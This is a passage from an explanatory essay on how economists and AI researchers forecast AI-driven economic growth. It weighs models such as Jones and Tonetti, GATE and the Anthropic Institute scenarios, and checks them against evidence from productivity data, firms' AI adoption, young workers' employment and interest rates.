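The 19 percent gain is also calculated with displaced workers idle. In this example cognitive workers earn half of all wages. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the same formula would give a gain of 48 percent. That would add 2 percent a year to growth if spread over twenty years, or 22 percent a year if spread over two. Much of the disagreement about growth rates is about how quickly such a gain arrives.

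Jones and Tonetti use historical data to estimate how much faster machines have improved at their tasks than workers, then run their model forward with two different rates of improvement. In the first run, machines throughout the economy keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030, and becomes infinite around 2060.

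They also vary what happens in the far future. Machines may eventually take every task, people may keep 3 percent of tasks for ever, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. At the slower rate, growth eventually explodes in the first case, sinks towards 0.5 percent a year in the second, and keeps rising slowly in the third. Yet all these paths are "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". As in the elasticity example, the data can't tell the models apart, but here the data would cover three generations rather than one small change.

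The historical estimate is itself shaky. To measure how many tasks firms had automated by each date, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on the gap in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The figure in the abstract also changed. The February wording, in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave a gap of at least 5 points on a slightly different definition, and the 29 March version gives 3, with a warning that the numbers may change.

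Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticised an earlier version of the paper, but most of the objections still apply:

- Ideas in the model improve machines at every task in the same proportion. In practice, firms would aim their research at whatever task was holding them back, because that is where the money would be.
- The model has only one kind of idea, so AI that improves AI has no separate place in it.
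- Jones and Tonetti fit the research process to the past 40 years or more. AI may change the process itself, for example by helping scientists to combine earlier work.
- AI may amount to a new kind of worker whose numbers grow with investment, which would relieve the shortage of human labour directly.
- Within each task, either a machine or a person does the work. If people and machines do the hardest tasks together, better machines would make people more productive at exactly the tasks that limit growth.

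The objection about directed research is the most damaging, because the slow acceleration depends on the last tasks staying as hard relative to the others as they are now. The point about digital workers adds less than it seems to, because a machine that replaces a person at a task is already capital in this model. Digital workers therefore amount to faster automation across many tasks at once. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

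Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger, accepts the paper's framework but expects automation to come earlier. That is the main reason the blogger forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the paper's fastest case.

### GATE and the supply of machine workers

In Epoch AI's GATE model, economic growth rises above 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and above 30 percent once it has automated 50 to 70 percent. Epoch AI was surprised to see such fast growth so long before full automation.

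Forecasts of explosive growth depend on the assumption that enough computing power can automate any task and that investors can buy that much. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reason that doubling the number of factories and workers would double output even without new ideas, and since more people also have more ideas, output should more than double. For most of history, extra output fed more people, whose ideas raised output again. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI workers would restore it, because a richer economy can build more of them. Output would also jump while the automation was happening.

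Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This leaves open how likely such growth is, and GATE can't settle that question because no past economy let investors expand the workforce by buying computing power. A reader who doubts that computing power alone will enable a machine to rewire an old house can reject GATE's result without finding an error in its equations.

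### One model, three futures

In September 2026, Korinek and Jones, whose forecasts are at opposite ends of the range, published a model with colleagues in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's in-house institute. They fixed the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 and varied how many tasks AI affects by 2030, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them.

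In the "substantial" scenario, by the start of 2030 AI affects 30 percent of the work that people do, firms use it on 40 percent of that work, and each use cuts costs by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about a third. Labour receives 60 percent of income. Hulten's theorem then gives a productivity gain of 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, because the economy also builds extra capital to do the automated work.

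| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role by 2030 | Used for 4% of work | Used for 12% of work | Does almost half of today's cognitive work |
| GDP in 2030, against no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Labour's share of income, now 60% | Slightly lower | 56% | 45% |

In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, and in the extreme one, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors don't assign probabilities to any of the scenarios. The inputs in the modest row and some of the other figures come from the summary in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026).

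In this model, AI spreads along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. Almost all the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, and the extreme scenario's 15 percent growth comes from the fast phase. Growth would fall back afterwards unless machines began to take over physical work. The model leaves out that possibility, which is partly why it stops in 2030. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent, by contrast, is a rate that lasts indefinitely.

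AI's help with research contributes very little even in the extreme scenario, where the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030. Research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so an economy about a third larger spends about a third more on research, but new ideas get harder to find and take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation.

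### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

Moll and Imas argue in their September 2026 essay that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to all hold at once, and that in practice they won't.

**Fast, economy-wide automation.** Automating part of the economy may be enough for very fast growth. In GATE, growth passes 20 percent with 30 percent of tasks automated, and in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario it reaches 15 percent without any automation of physical work. But both still need the automation to happen within a few years, whereas past technologies took about twenty years to reach half of businesses.

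**Rapid growth depends on people continuing to spend heavily on what gets automated.** They may instead spend their new wealth on messy jobs that machines can't do, on scarce land and materials, or on services valued partly because a human provides them (Imas, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, called these the relational sector). Suppose half of spending goes on automated goods, whose output grows 50 percent a year, and half on everything else, which grows 2 percent. Total growth starts at 26 percent. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, spending shifts away from the automated goods as they get cheaper, and growth drops below 10 percent after about four years. Coey's point about directed research is the best answer to this objection. As spending moves to the remaining jobs, the reward for automating them grows, and inventors would have those four years to automate them or to create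 new machine-made goods that people want.

Fast growth needs buyers for the output and firms that invest to produce it. Owners can spend or invest the income that workers lose, but that doesn't guarantee enough demand, since the same is true in a recession, when factories stand idle. The need for investment is harder to meet. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth implies that people save and invest about 56 percent of output. Jones and Tonetti assume 20 percent, roughly the American rate. At that rate, Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy would not grow at all, because new machines would only replace those wearing out. Machines in that economy earn 40 percent a year after depreciation, which should attract a lot of saving. In Moll's research with Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, saving responds strongly to returns, but over decades. Korinek and colleagues halved that response because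 they were looking only as far as 2030.

**No AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** An attack reduces output once, while growth compounds. If an economy growing 15 percent lost 5 percent of its output to an attack, it would still grow about 9 percent that year, and faster the next year if it recovered. Attacks would have to keep getting larger to hold growth in single digits, and AI will help defenders too. But Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that where every task is essential, damaging one can be very costly, and he gives the hacking of the financial system as an example. Fear of such attacks might also make firms slower to adopt AI.

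A few years of fast growth don't seem to require AI to automate research and cause explosive technology growth. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, building more machines produces 18 percent growth with no speed-up in research, and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches 15 percent with almost none. Sustaining such rates for fifteen years, if people invest as they do today, would probably require much better machines and therefore faster research.

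A list of five conditions makes the conclusion look less likely than it may be. If each condition had a 60 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be about 8 percent. But they aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate research would also be good at automating everything else, and the conclusion may not require all five. Still, speed and investment are serious obstacles, and nobody has shown that either will be overcome by the late 2030s.

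### Clancy on weak arguments

Matt Clancy, an economist who took the sceptical side in Asterisk's 2023 debate about explosive growth, wrote an essay for the magazine in August 2026 on why technologists and economists cannot agree. He thinks both sides have repeated the same arguments ever since the debate, about bottlenecks, the spread of technology and the limits of intelligence, and that neither has persuaded the other, even when forecasters had money at stake and weeks to study each other's reasoning. He explains this by saying that "our arguments are weak."

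Clancy considers economic models weak evidence. Evidence should change people's prior beliefs only to the extent that it is more probable under one view than under the other. Clancy's example is Jones and Tonetti's paper, whose simulations range from business as usual to growth above 20 percent, depending on the assumptions. Readers who began with either view can find a simulation that matches it. He thinks the two camps disagree because of a lifetime of other evidence, almost none of it about AI.

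He concedes that the argument is partly circular if a weak argument is defined as one that fails to persuade. The elasticity example supports him without circularity, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1 for any reader. Someone who gives explosive growth a 2.5 percent chance would need evidence 13 times as probable under explosive growth as without it to reach the AI experts' 25 percent. Evidence only twice as probable would move that person to about 5 percent and the experts to 40 percent.

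*The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, shows where some of the starting beliefs come from. Besiroglu said that another acceleration, after farming and industry, would be something of a historical norm, and that countries catching up with richer ones have often had double-digit growth. But those countries were copying existing technology, and an economy at the frontier can't grow that way. Clancy, the sceptic, replied that the further people take a model from the setting it was built for, the less certain they should be that its simplifications are harmless.

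Moll and Imas offer a less flattering explanation for the high forecasts. They suspect that people in AI extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, that some have a motive to believe in fast growth, and that others are persuaded by the elegance of growth theory. All of this may be true, but an economist who has spent a career studying a steadily growing country also extrapolates from familiar surroundings. Clancy's account has the advantage of explaining both camps' forecasts without assuming that either camp reasons badly.

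## What can near-term data tell us about the distant case?

Clancy's rule for weighing evidence applies to economic statistics as well as to models. People on both sides of the debate claim each new productivity figure as support. Under the rule, the odds of one view against another after a figure comes out are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the figure's probability under the first view divided by its probability under the second. If the figure was equally likely under both views, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however striking the figure is.

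### Ten years without an explosion

One of the two forecasters discussed earlier gives a 2.5 percent chance, and the other a 25 percent chance, that the world economy will grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. Suppose each spreads that chance evenly over 75 years, and the first ten years pass without such growth.

1. The lower forecaster put 2.5 × 10/75 = 0.33 percent on those ten years, and so gave a 99.67 percent chance to what happened.
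2. The higher forecaster put 25 × 10/75 = 3.33 percent on them, and so gave it a 96.67 percent chance.
3. The likelihood ratio is 99.67/96.67, or about 1.03.

Ten years of data therefore shift the odds by about 3 percent. Someone who began by thinking both forecasters equally likely to be right would now give the lower forecaster a 50.8 percent chance. The higher forecaster should cut their probability for the years left until 2100 from 25 to about 22 percent. Even waiting until 2100 would move the odds to only 1.3 to 1 in favor of the lower forecaster, as calculated earlier.

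The answer changes a great deal if the second forecaster expected the event soon. In the table, the lower forecaster's view stays the same.

| The other forecaster's view | Chance it gave to a quiet decade | Odds for the lower forecaster afterwards | Chance that the lower forecaster is right, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, spread evenly over 75 years | 96.7% | 1.03 to 1 | 50.8% |
| 25%, all of it within ten years | 75% | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
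| 80%, all of it within ten years | 20% | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 25%, none of it within ten years | 100% | Just under 1 to 1 | 49.9% |

Aschenbrenner's forecast resembles the third row, so a quiet decade would count heavily against it. A forecaster in the second row would have no probability left for explosive growth and would need a new reason to keep expecting it. In the last row, the quiet decade very slightly favours the higher forecaster. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is a claim about what follows full automation, so ordinary growth before then has no bearing on it.

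AI Frontiers warns that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence when lags are long. A missing sign always counts against a view on which it was more likely to appear than on rival views, but in the first row the effect is only 3 percent.

### Productivity

Some forecasters expect smaller signs before an explosion in growth, so they can look for evidence now. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, thinks one sign has arrived. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the past decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had still grown at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more than economists had thought.

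One good year is weak evidence even of a new trend, because American productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. It exceeded 4 percent in 2020, when the pandemic put many low-paid people out of work, and was negative in 2022. Growth of 2.7 percent in one year is therefore only about 1.5 times as probable if the trend has risen to 2.7 percent as if it is still 1.4 percent. It would take about six such years in a row to reach odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher trend.

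People also seem to use AI too little at work for it to explain the whole rise in productivity growth. According to an Economist article in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, the share of American work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025, and only about 13 percent of working-age adults use it every day. If AI made those hours 30 percent more productive, the extra 1.6 points would raise output per hour by about 0.5 percent. Productivity growth was 1.3 points above its average, so AI would not fully explain the rise even if its use had grown twice as fast. In February 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook also thought it was too soon to see AI's effects in the aggregate figures (Cook (2026), in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*).

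If productivity keeps growing at 2.7 percent a year and AI turns out to be the reason, Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 percentage points a year is far too low and Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points is about right. We would still learn little about whether growth will become explosive. American productivity also grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, largely because of computers, and then slowed. A forecaster who expects the economy to grow 4 percent a year in 2040 and one who expects 20 percent could both have predicted productivity growth of 2.7 percent for 2025.

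### Firms' adoption

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, during which the Census Bureau asked the same question. AI Frontiers, also citing Census data, reported in May that the share was below 10 percent in most sectors. The figures probably differ partly because the bureau widened its question in late 2025 to cover any business use of AI.

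If adoption follows the S-shaped curve that Korinek and his colleagues assume, a rise in the share of firms using AI from 18 to 22 percent in eight months implies that half will use it by about the start of 2030. That would be seven years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with about twenty years for earlier technologies. This estimate is relevant to Goldman Sachs's forecast, in which a ten-year boom starts at widespread adoption, and to Moll and Imas's doubt that firms will automate quickly enough for double-digit growth by the late 2030s.

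A firm counts as an adopter even if only one employee uses AI to draft letters, so the adoption rate has little bearing on how much work AI will eventually do or how productive it will make the firms that use it. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether adoption spreads from technology and finance into health care, where licensing and liability are obstacles. If adoption stalls there, that would support the OECD's low estimate, which assumes that such obstacles last.

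### Young workers

The clearest sign of a change in the labour market is among people starting their careers. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers (reported in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Older workers saw little effect. The three economists' August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts young people's employment in such jobs 19 percent below that of their peers.

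The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. If AI caused it, firms that adopted AI should have cut their young staff more than firms that didn't. In Danish data, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline for young workers, but no strong link between the decline and whether a worker's own firm had adopted generative AI. That result is more likely if something else hit the same occupations, such as the end of a hiring boom in software. It doesn't rule out AI, because a firm may stop hiring juniors before it adopts AI if it expects AI to do their work.

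Wage data make the evidence even harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues note that wages in the exposed jobs rose while employment fell, possibly because firms kept fewer but more experienced people. Another study they cite found that wages in exposed sectors had not fallen.

This evidence bears on forecasts for the next few years, such as Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that AI could push American unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Unemployment was 4.3 percent when Cook spoke, and layoffs were low, although she noted falling demand for coders. The evidence does not help us evaluate forecasts of a later wage collapse. In Korinek and Suh's baseline, wages rise slightly before collapsing, so they and their critics would both expect steady wages today.

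Better evidence about AI's abilities would not settle most of the dispute. Karger and colleagues asked economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can assist in any home or factory. Even in that scenario, economists forecast economic growth of only 3.5 percent a year by 2050.

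The survey found that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they hold different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. This conflicts with Cunningham's view that forecasts differ mostly because they assume different capabilities. If Karger and colleagues are right, an impressive new model is weak evidence about growth, because an economist who expects 3.5 percent growth with very capable AI and a researcher who expects 20 percent may have thought that model equally likely to arrive.

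### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus designed a more systematic check in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defined a singularity as a boundary after which economic growth speeds up sharply as improvements in computing cascade through the economy. He built a growth model with such a boundary and worked out what people should observe as the economy approaches it.

Nordhaus proposed six signs of an approaching singularity, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists. They include an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one, faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, a rising ratio of capital to output, and a rising share for information capital (computers and software). Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, reports that the best estimates for four of the six went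 in the opposite direction. Productivity growth, for instance, was slowing, but the model required it to speed up. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, which a forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, takes to mean not before 2100.

But an economy heading for such a singularity could look ordinary for a long time. In one simulation that Hanson describes, the number of workers stays constant, machines improve 10 percent a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. In a simplified version that ignores any extra machines people build, suppose the improving machines earn 20 percent of all income at the start. They then add 2 percentage points (20 percent of 10) to annual growth, and their share of income rises slowly as they improve.

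| | Machines' share of income | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 2.0% |
| After 10 years | 23% | 2.3% |
| After 50 years | 39% | 3.9% |
| After 100 years | 63% | 6.3% |

In the first decade of Nordhaus's simulation, growth rises by 0.3 points, far less than productivity growth varies from year to year. Capital's measured share can also move by three points for unrelated reasons, such as changes in house prices. His negative results are therefore good evidence that a fast approach had not begun, but poor evidence about a slow one. They also cannot rule out a sudden one, because his simulation uses a fixed elasticity, and machines that could do every task would change it.

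Stanford's lab now checks his signs and others every month, using rules set in advance for judging each one so that nobody can pick the indicators that suit their case. As of 1 July 2026 the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab). This is strong evidence against forecasts of explosive growth by 2027 but very little evidence against forecasts of it around 2060. The lab also says that positive readings would be consistent with a takeoff but would not prove that one was coming.

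### Lags

Optimistic forecasters often explain weak data by pointing out that new technologies take time to pay off. According to AI Frontiers, electrification took 40 years and computerisation 20. American factories began buying electric motors in the 1890s, but many owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity took off in the 1920s, after factories had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of work.

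Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call the resulting pattern a J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. In the first year it assigns five of them to redesigning the work around AI, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity drops 5 percent, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. The next year all 100 workers are back in production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises 16 percent, although the real improvement is 10 percent.

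Brynjolfsson interprets the 2025 figures as a sign that the American economy began to move out of the investment phase. If so, part of the 2.7 percent is the same kind of overstatement and will fade. The J-curve is a reason to discount both disappointing early figures and the good ones that follow.

Lags also make forecasts harder to test. If a forecaster says only that the gains will come eventually, a disappointing year doesn't count against the forecast. To get credit for predicting a boom, a forecaster has to say beforehand roughly when it should start. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Anyone who concluded that they would never show up there was proved wrong within ten years.

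### When old relationships stop holding

Waiting for more data won't help if the relationships in the data change. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that economists cannot safely use relationships estimated under one policy to predict the effects of another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In American data from the 1960s, unemployment was lower in years of higher inflation, and many economists inferred that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. But once people came to expect inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together. The earlier pattern had depended on inflation being unexpected.

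Lucas was concerned with government policy, but the same problem arises when technology changes. Economists might estimate from past automation that displaced workers find new occupations within several years and that wages then recover. This happens partly because young people spend years training for the new occupations, since they expect careers of thirty years or more. If they expected machines to take over each new occupation within five years, many would not train, and the recovery would fail even if there were jobs for trained people. Data from the years when workers still expected long careers could not show this.

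Lucas proposed building models on things that policy changes don't affect, such as people's tastes and the available technology. Superintelligence would alter technology, so economists have to rely mostly on tastes. One of the simplest assumptions about tastes is that an extra dollar matters less to a person when they are rich than when they are poor, and that assumption links expected growth to interest rates.

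### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Someone who buys a thirty-year bond today has to guess how much they will want the money in thirty years. Today's bond prices are therefore data about what people expect in the distant future, whereas productivity can be measured only after the fact.

The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. Suppose a person spends $100 this year and expects to spend g percent more next year. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1 divided by the person's spending that year, and the person values anything next year 1 percent less out of impatience.

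1. Lending a dollar today costs the person 1/100 in wellbeing.
2. Next year the loan returns 1 + r dollars, each worth 1/(100 × (1 + g)), which impatience reduces by a factor of 1.01.
3. The person will lend only if the return at least makes up for the cost, which requires 1 + r to be at least 1.01 × (1 + g).

If a person expects their spending to grow by 1 percent over the next year, an interest rate of 2 percent is enough to make them willing to lend. If they expect it to grow by 30 percent, they need 31 percent, because a dollar is worth much more to them now than it will be next year. Others who expect the same growth also want to borrow, so the market rate must rise until some people are willing to lend.

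*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, to relate the real interest rate r to economic growth g. Here ρ is impatience and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2. Even at 2, with ρ at about 1 percent, growth of 30 percent implies an interest rate of about 16 percent. Expecting AI to kill everyone also raises rates, because people who don't expect to be alive have no reason to save. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because growth may raise them while the risk of extinction lowers them.

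Chow and colleagues also tested the link with data from inflation-linked government bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede higher growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Surveys of forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. But no country in the sample grew at close to 30 percent for a decade, so the Lucas critique applies here too.

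### What today's interest rates rule out

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an early 2023 forum post, citing a thirty-year real rate of about 1.6 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In March 2026 Basil Halperin put the rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal range. He took this as a sign that markets aren't strongly confident that 30 percent growth will come soon (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

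The phrase "strong confidence" matters because a moderate chance of explosive growth would barely affect the interest rate. Suppose growth per person will stay at 1 percent a year for 20 years and then may jump permanently to 30 percent. If it jumps, people will be about 20 times richer by year 30, so the payout from a bond maturing then will be worth almost nothing to them. A buyer would therefore treat an explosion much like a default. A 25 percent chance of default lowers the bond's price by about a quarter, which over 30 years adds less than one percentage point a year to the interest rate.

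| Chance that growth jumps to 30% after 20 years | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 6.7% |
| Certain | 11.7% |

A rate of 2.75 percent is hard to reconcile with the last two rows. It doesn't help distinguish among the first three, because economists don't know the ordinary rate to within a point. The AI experts' 25 percent chance also covers the whole period to 2100. Spread evenly, it implies a 10 percent chance within thirty years, which would add at most a third of a point to the rate. Interest rates are good evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, if markets are competent, but they give almost no reason to favor the superforecasters over the AI experts or the reverse.

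The rise in interest rates since 2023 is equally hard to interpret. Halperin attributes the increase since the pandemic mostly to central banks fighting inflation. He adds that AI companies are probably already raising rates by borrowing for data centres, and mentions a Meta bond issue of about $27 billion. Cook also thinks that investment in AI may have raised the neutral rate, the interest rate that keeps inflation stable at full employment. But she says the neutral rate could fall later if AI concentrates income among people who are already well off.

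### Could AI lower interest rates?

Chow and colleagues find that growth raises real interest rates if it makes an extra dollar less valuable, and they list cases in which it would not. If people care only about how they compare with others, growth that lifts everyone equally leaves the value of a dollar unchanged. New products can have the same effect, as in Trammell's examples, because rich people keep finding new things they want. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) similarly objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Uncertainty also lowers rates, since people save more when they might end up poor, but under the assumptions used here, the standard deviation of growth would have to be about 77 percentage points a year to cancel the effect of 30 percent growth.

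Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, makes the most direct challenge to the derivation above, which assumes that the person setting the price of bonds will share in the growth. If the typical buyer is instead a worker who expects AI to halve their spending over ten years, then g is about −7 percent a year, and the worker would accept a real rate of −6 percent to keep money somewhere safe.

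In Maresca's model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls nearly to zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares climbs from 6 percent to over 20 percent (Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026)). In his earlier model, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), expecting AI raises rates, because people compete now for the wealth that will later determine their share of what machines produce. Whether expecting AI raises or lowers rates therefore depends on who gains and what they can do about it beforehand. A low rate may mean that savers expect fast growth for other people, which also weakens the evidence against Aschenbrenner.

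### Bond yields around model releases

Many things affect interest rates, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how they changed around specific news. It tracks US government bond yields, the interest rates the bonds pay at their current price, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. By the simple theory, a release that showed faster progress should raise long-term yields.

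Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The drop began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted about six weeks afterwards. To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for testing many maturities at once, they found a movement as extreme as the actual one about 4 percent of the time in the 15 trading days on either side of the date, and about 13 percent of the time in the 30 days on either side, so the result for the longer window is much less convincing.

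Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to sort the releases into good and bad news. The forecast arrival of general AI moved closer on 17 dates and further away on 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 dates, and in both windows a fall that large would be rare by chance. Yields did not rise after the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even those releases were mildly good news, because the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040 still rose slightly on average.

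Taken literally, the simple theory allows two interpretations of these results. In the first, each release cut the annual growth in spending that investors expect by about 0.05 percentage points, or almost 1.5 points over all 30 releases, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally have. In the second, the releases together cut the yearly chance that investors assign to an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering, by about 2.9 percentage points. Investors must then have put that chance at 2.9 percent or more in 2022, which implies a chance of nearly 60 percent over thirty years. Investors are so unlikely to have held either set of beliefs that the theory is probably missing something.

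Maresca's account is one possible explanation for the fall in yields, since good news for AI could be bad news for the workers who hold bonds. Another is that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save most of the gain, which pushes rates down. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi checked this against the price of insurance on American government debt and found no clear pattern around the model releases. It is also unclear why yields rise when developers release models whose weights anyone can download, as Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

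The evidence for the fall in yields is fairly good but not overwhelming. The point estimates have the same sign in 2023, 2024 and 2025 taken separately, and the result holds after controlling for other economic news, but dropping certain sets of two or three dates makes it statistically insignificant. Share prices, including Nvidia's, moved no more on the dates studied than on random dates.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy, and even that inference depends on theory. Yields are unlikely to fall if investors expect everyone to get richer, but fairly likely to fall if they expect the owners of capital to get richer while workers lose out. Yields would also fall if investors had come to expect disappointing growth. The results therefore count against forecasts of high growth that enriches everyone, but they don't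 distinguish other high-growth forecasts from sceptical ones.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 Citrini Research, which writes for investors, published a widely read essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace software engineers, analysts and middle managers with AI, and the people who lose their jobs spend less. Companies respond to weak demand by cutting costs with more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Output keeps rising while income from work almost vanishes, and Citrini called the result "ghost GDP". Share prices fell around the time the essay came out, and some people blamed the essay.

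Halperin doubts that the story holds together, because the income from whatever firms produce has to go to someone. But owners may spend less of it than workers would have. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive and owners spend 50. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 40 percent, consumer spending drops from 74 to 66 percent of income. This drop causes a slump only if no firm, government or foreigner uses the savings, and falling interest rates would normally encourage them to. Alex Imas, who later wrote the growth essay with Moll, tested the Citrini story in three economic models in which demand or investment could collapse. According to David Beckworth, who interviewed Halperin, all three needed extreme assumptions to produce a collapse.

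Some of the data fit the essay's opening stage. In 2025 the American economy grew at a healthy pace but added only 181,000 jobs, down from 1.46 million in 2024, and young people lost ground in occupations exposed to AI. An ordinary productivity boom could produce similar figures, so they barely favour one account over the other. The low unemployment and few layoffs that Cook described in the month the essay appeared fit the boom better, although Citrini's supporters could say that the loop had only just begun.

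Citrini's scenario has income from work vanishing by June 2028. For that to happen, it would have to fall much faster than in even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which leaves labour with 45 percent of income in 2030. If it doesn't, Citrini's timing will have been wrong, but that won't be evidence against Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, which doesn't depend on a fall in demand.

Interest rates offer an earlier check, because long-term real rates should have been falling if investors expected savings to pile up with nobody willing to use them. About a month after the essay appeared, Halperin found that the thirty-year rate was at its highest in two decades.

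## How can forecasts that may never resolve be judged?

Interest rates and employment figures help in judging forecasts that come with dates, but they help little with questions such as what happens after full automation, or how likely growth is to pass 15 percent in some year before 2100. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to reward careful, honest forecasting. They can pay people to predict each other's answers, ask them about nearer events that bear on the distant one, or invite them to bet. None of these methods rewards quite the same thing as being right, and the difference matters most when forecasters begin with very different views.

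### Predicting other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method for long-range questions and for questions about what a policy would do if adopted.

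Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the appeal of scoring teams on how well they match each other's forecasts with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If each team expects the other to look hard for the truth, the best way to match the other's forecast is to do the same.

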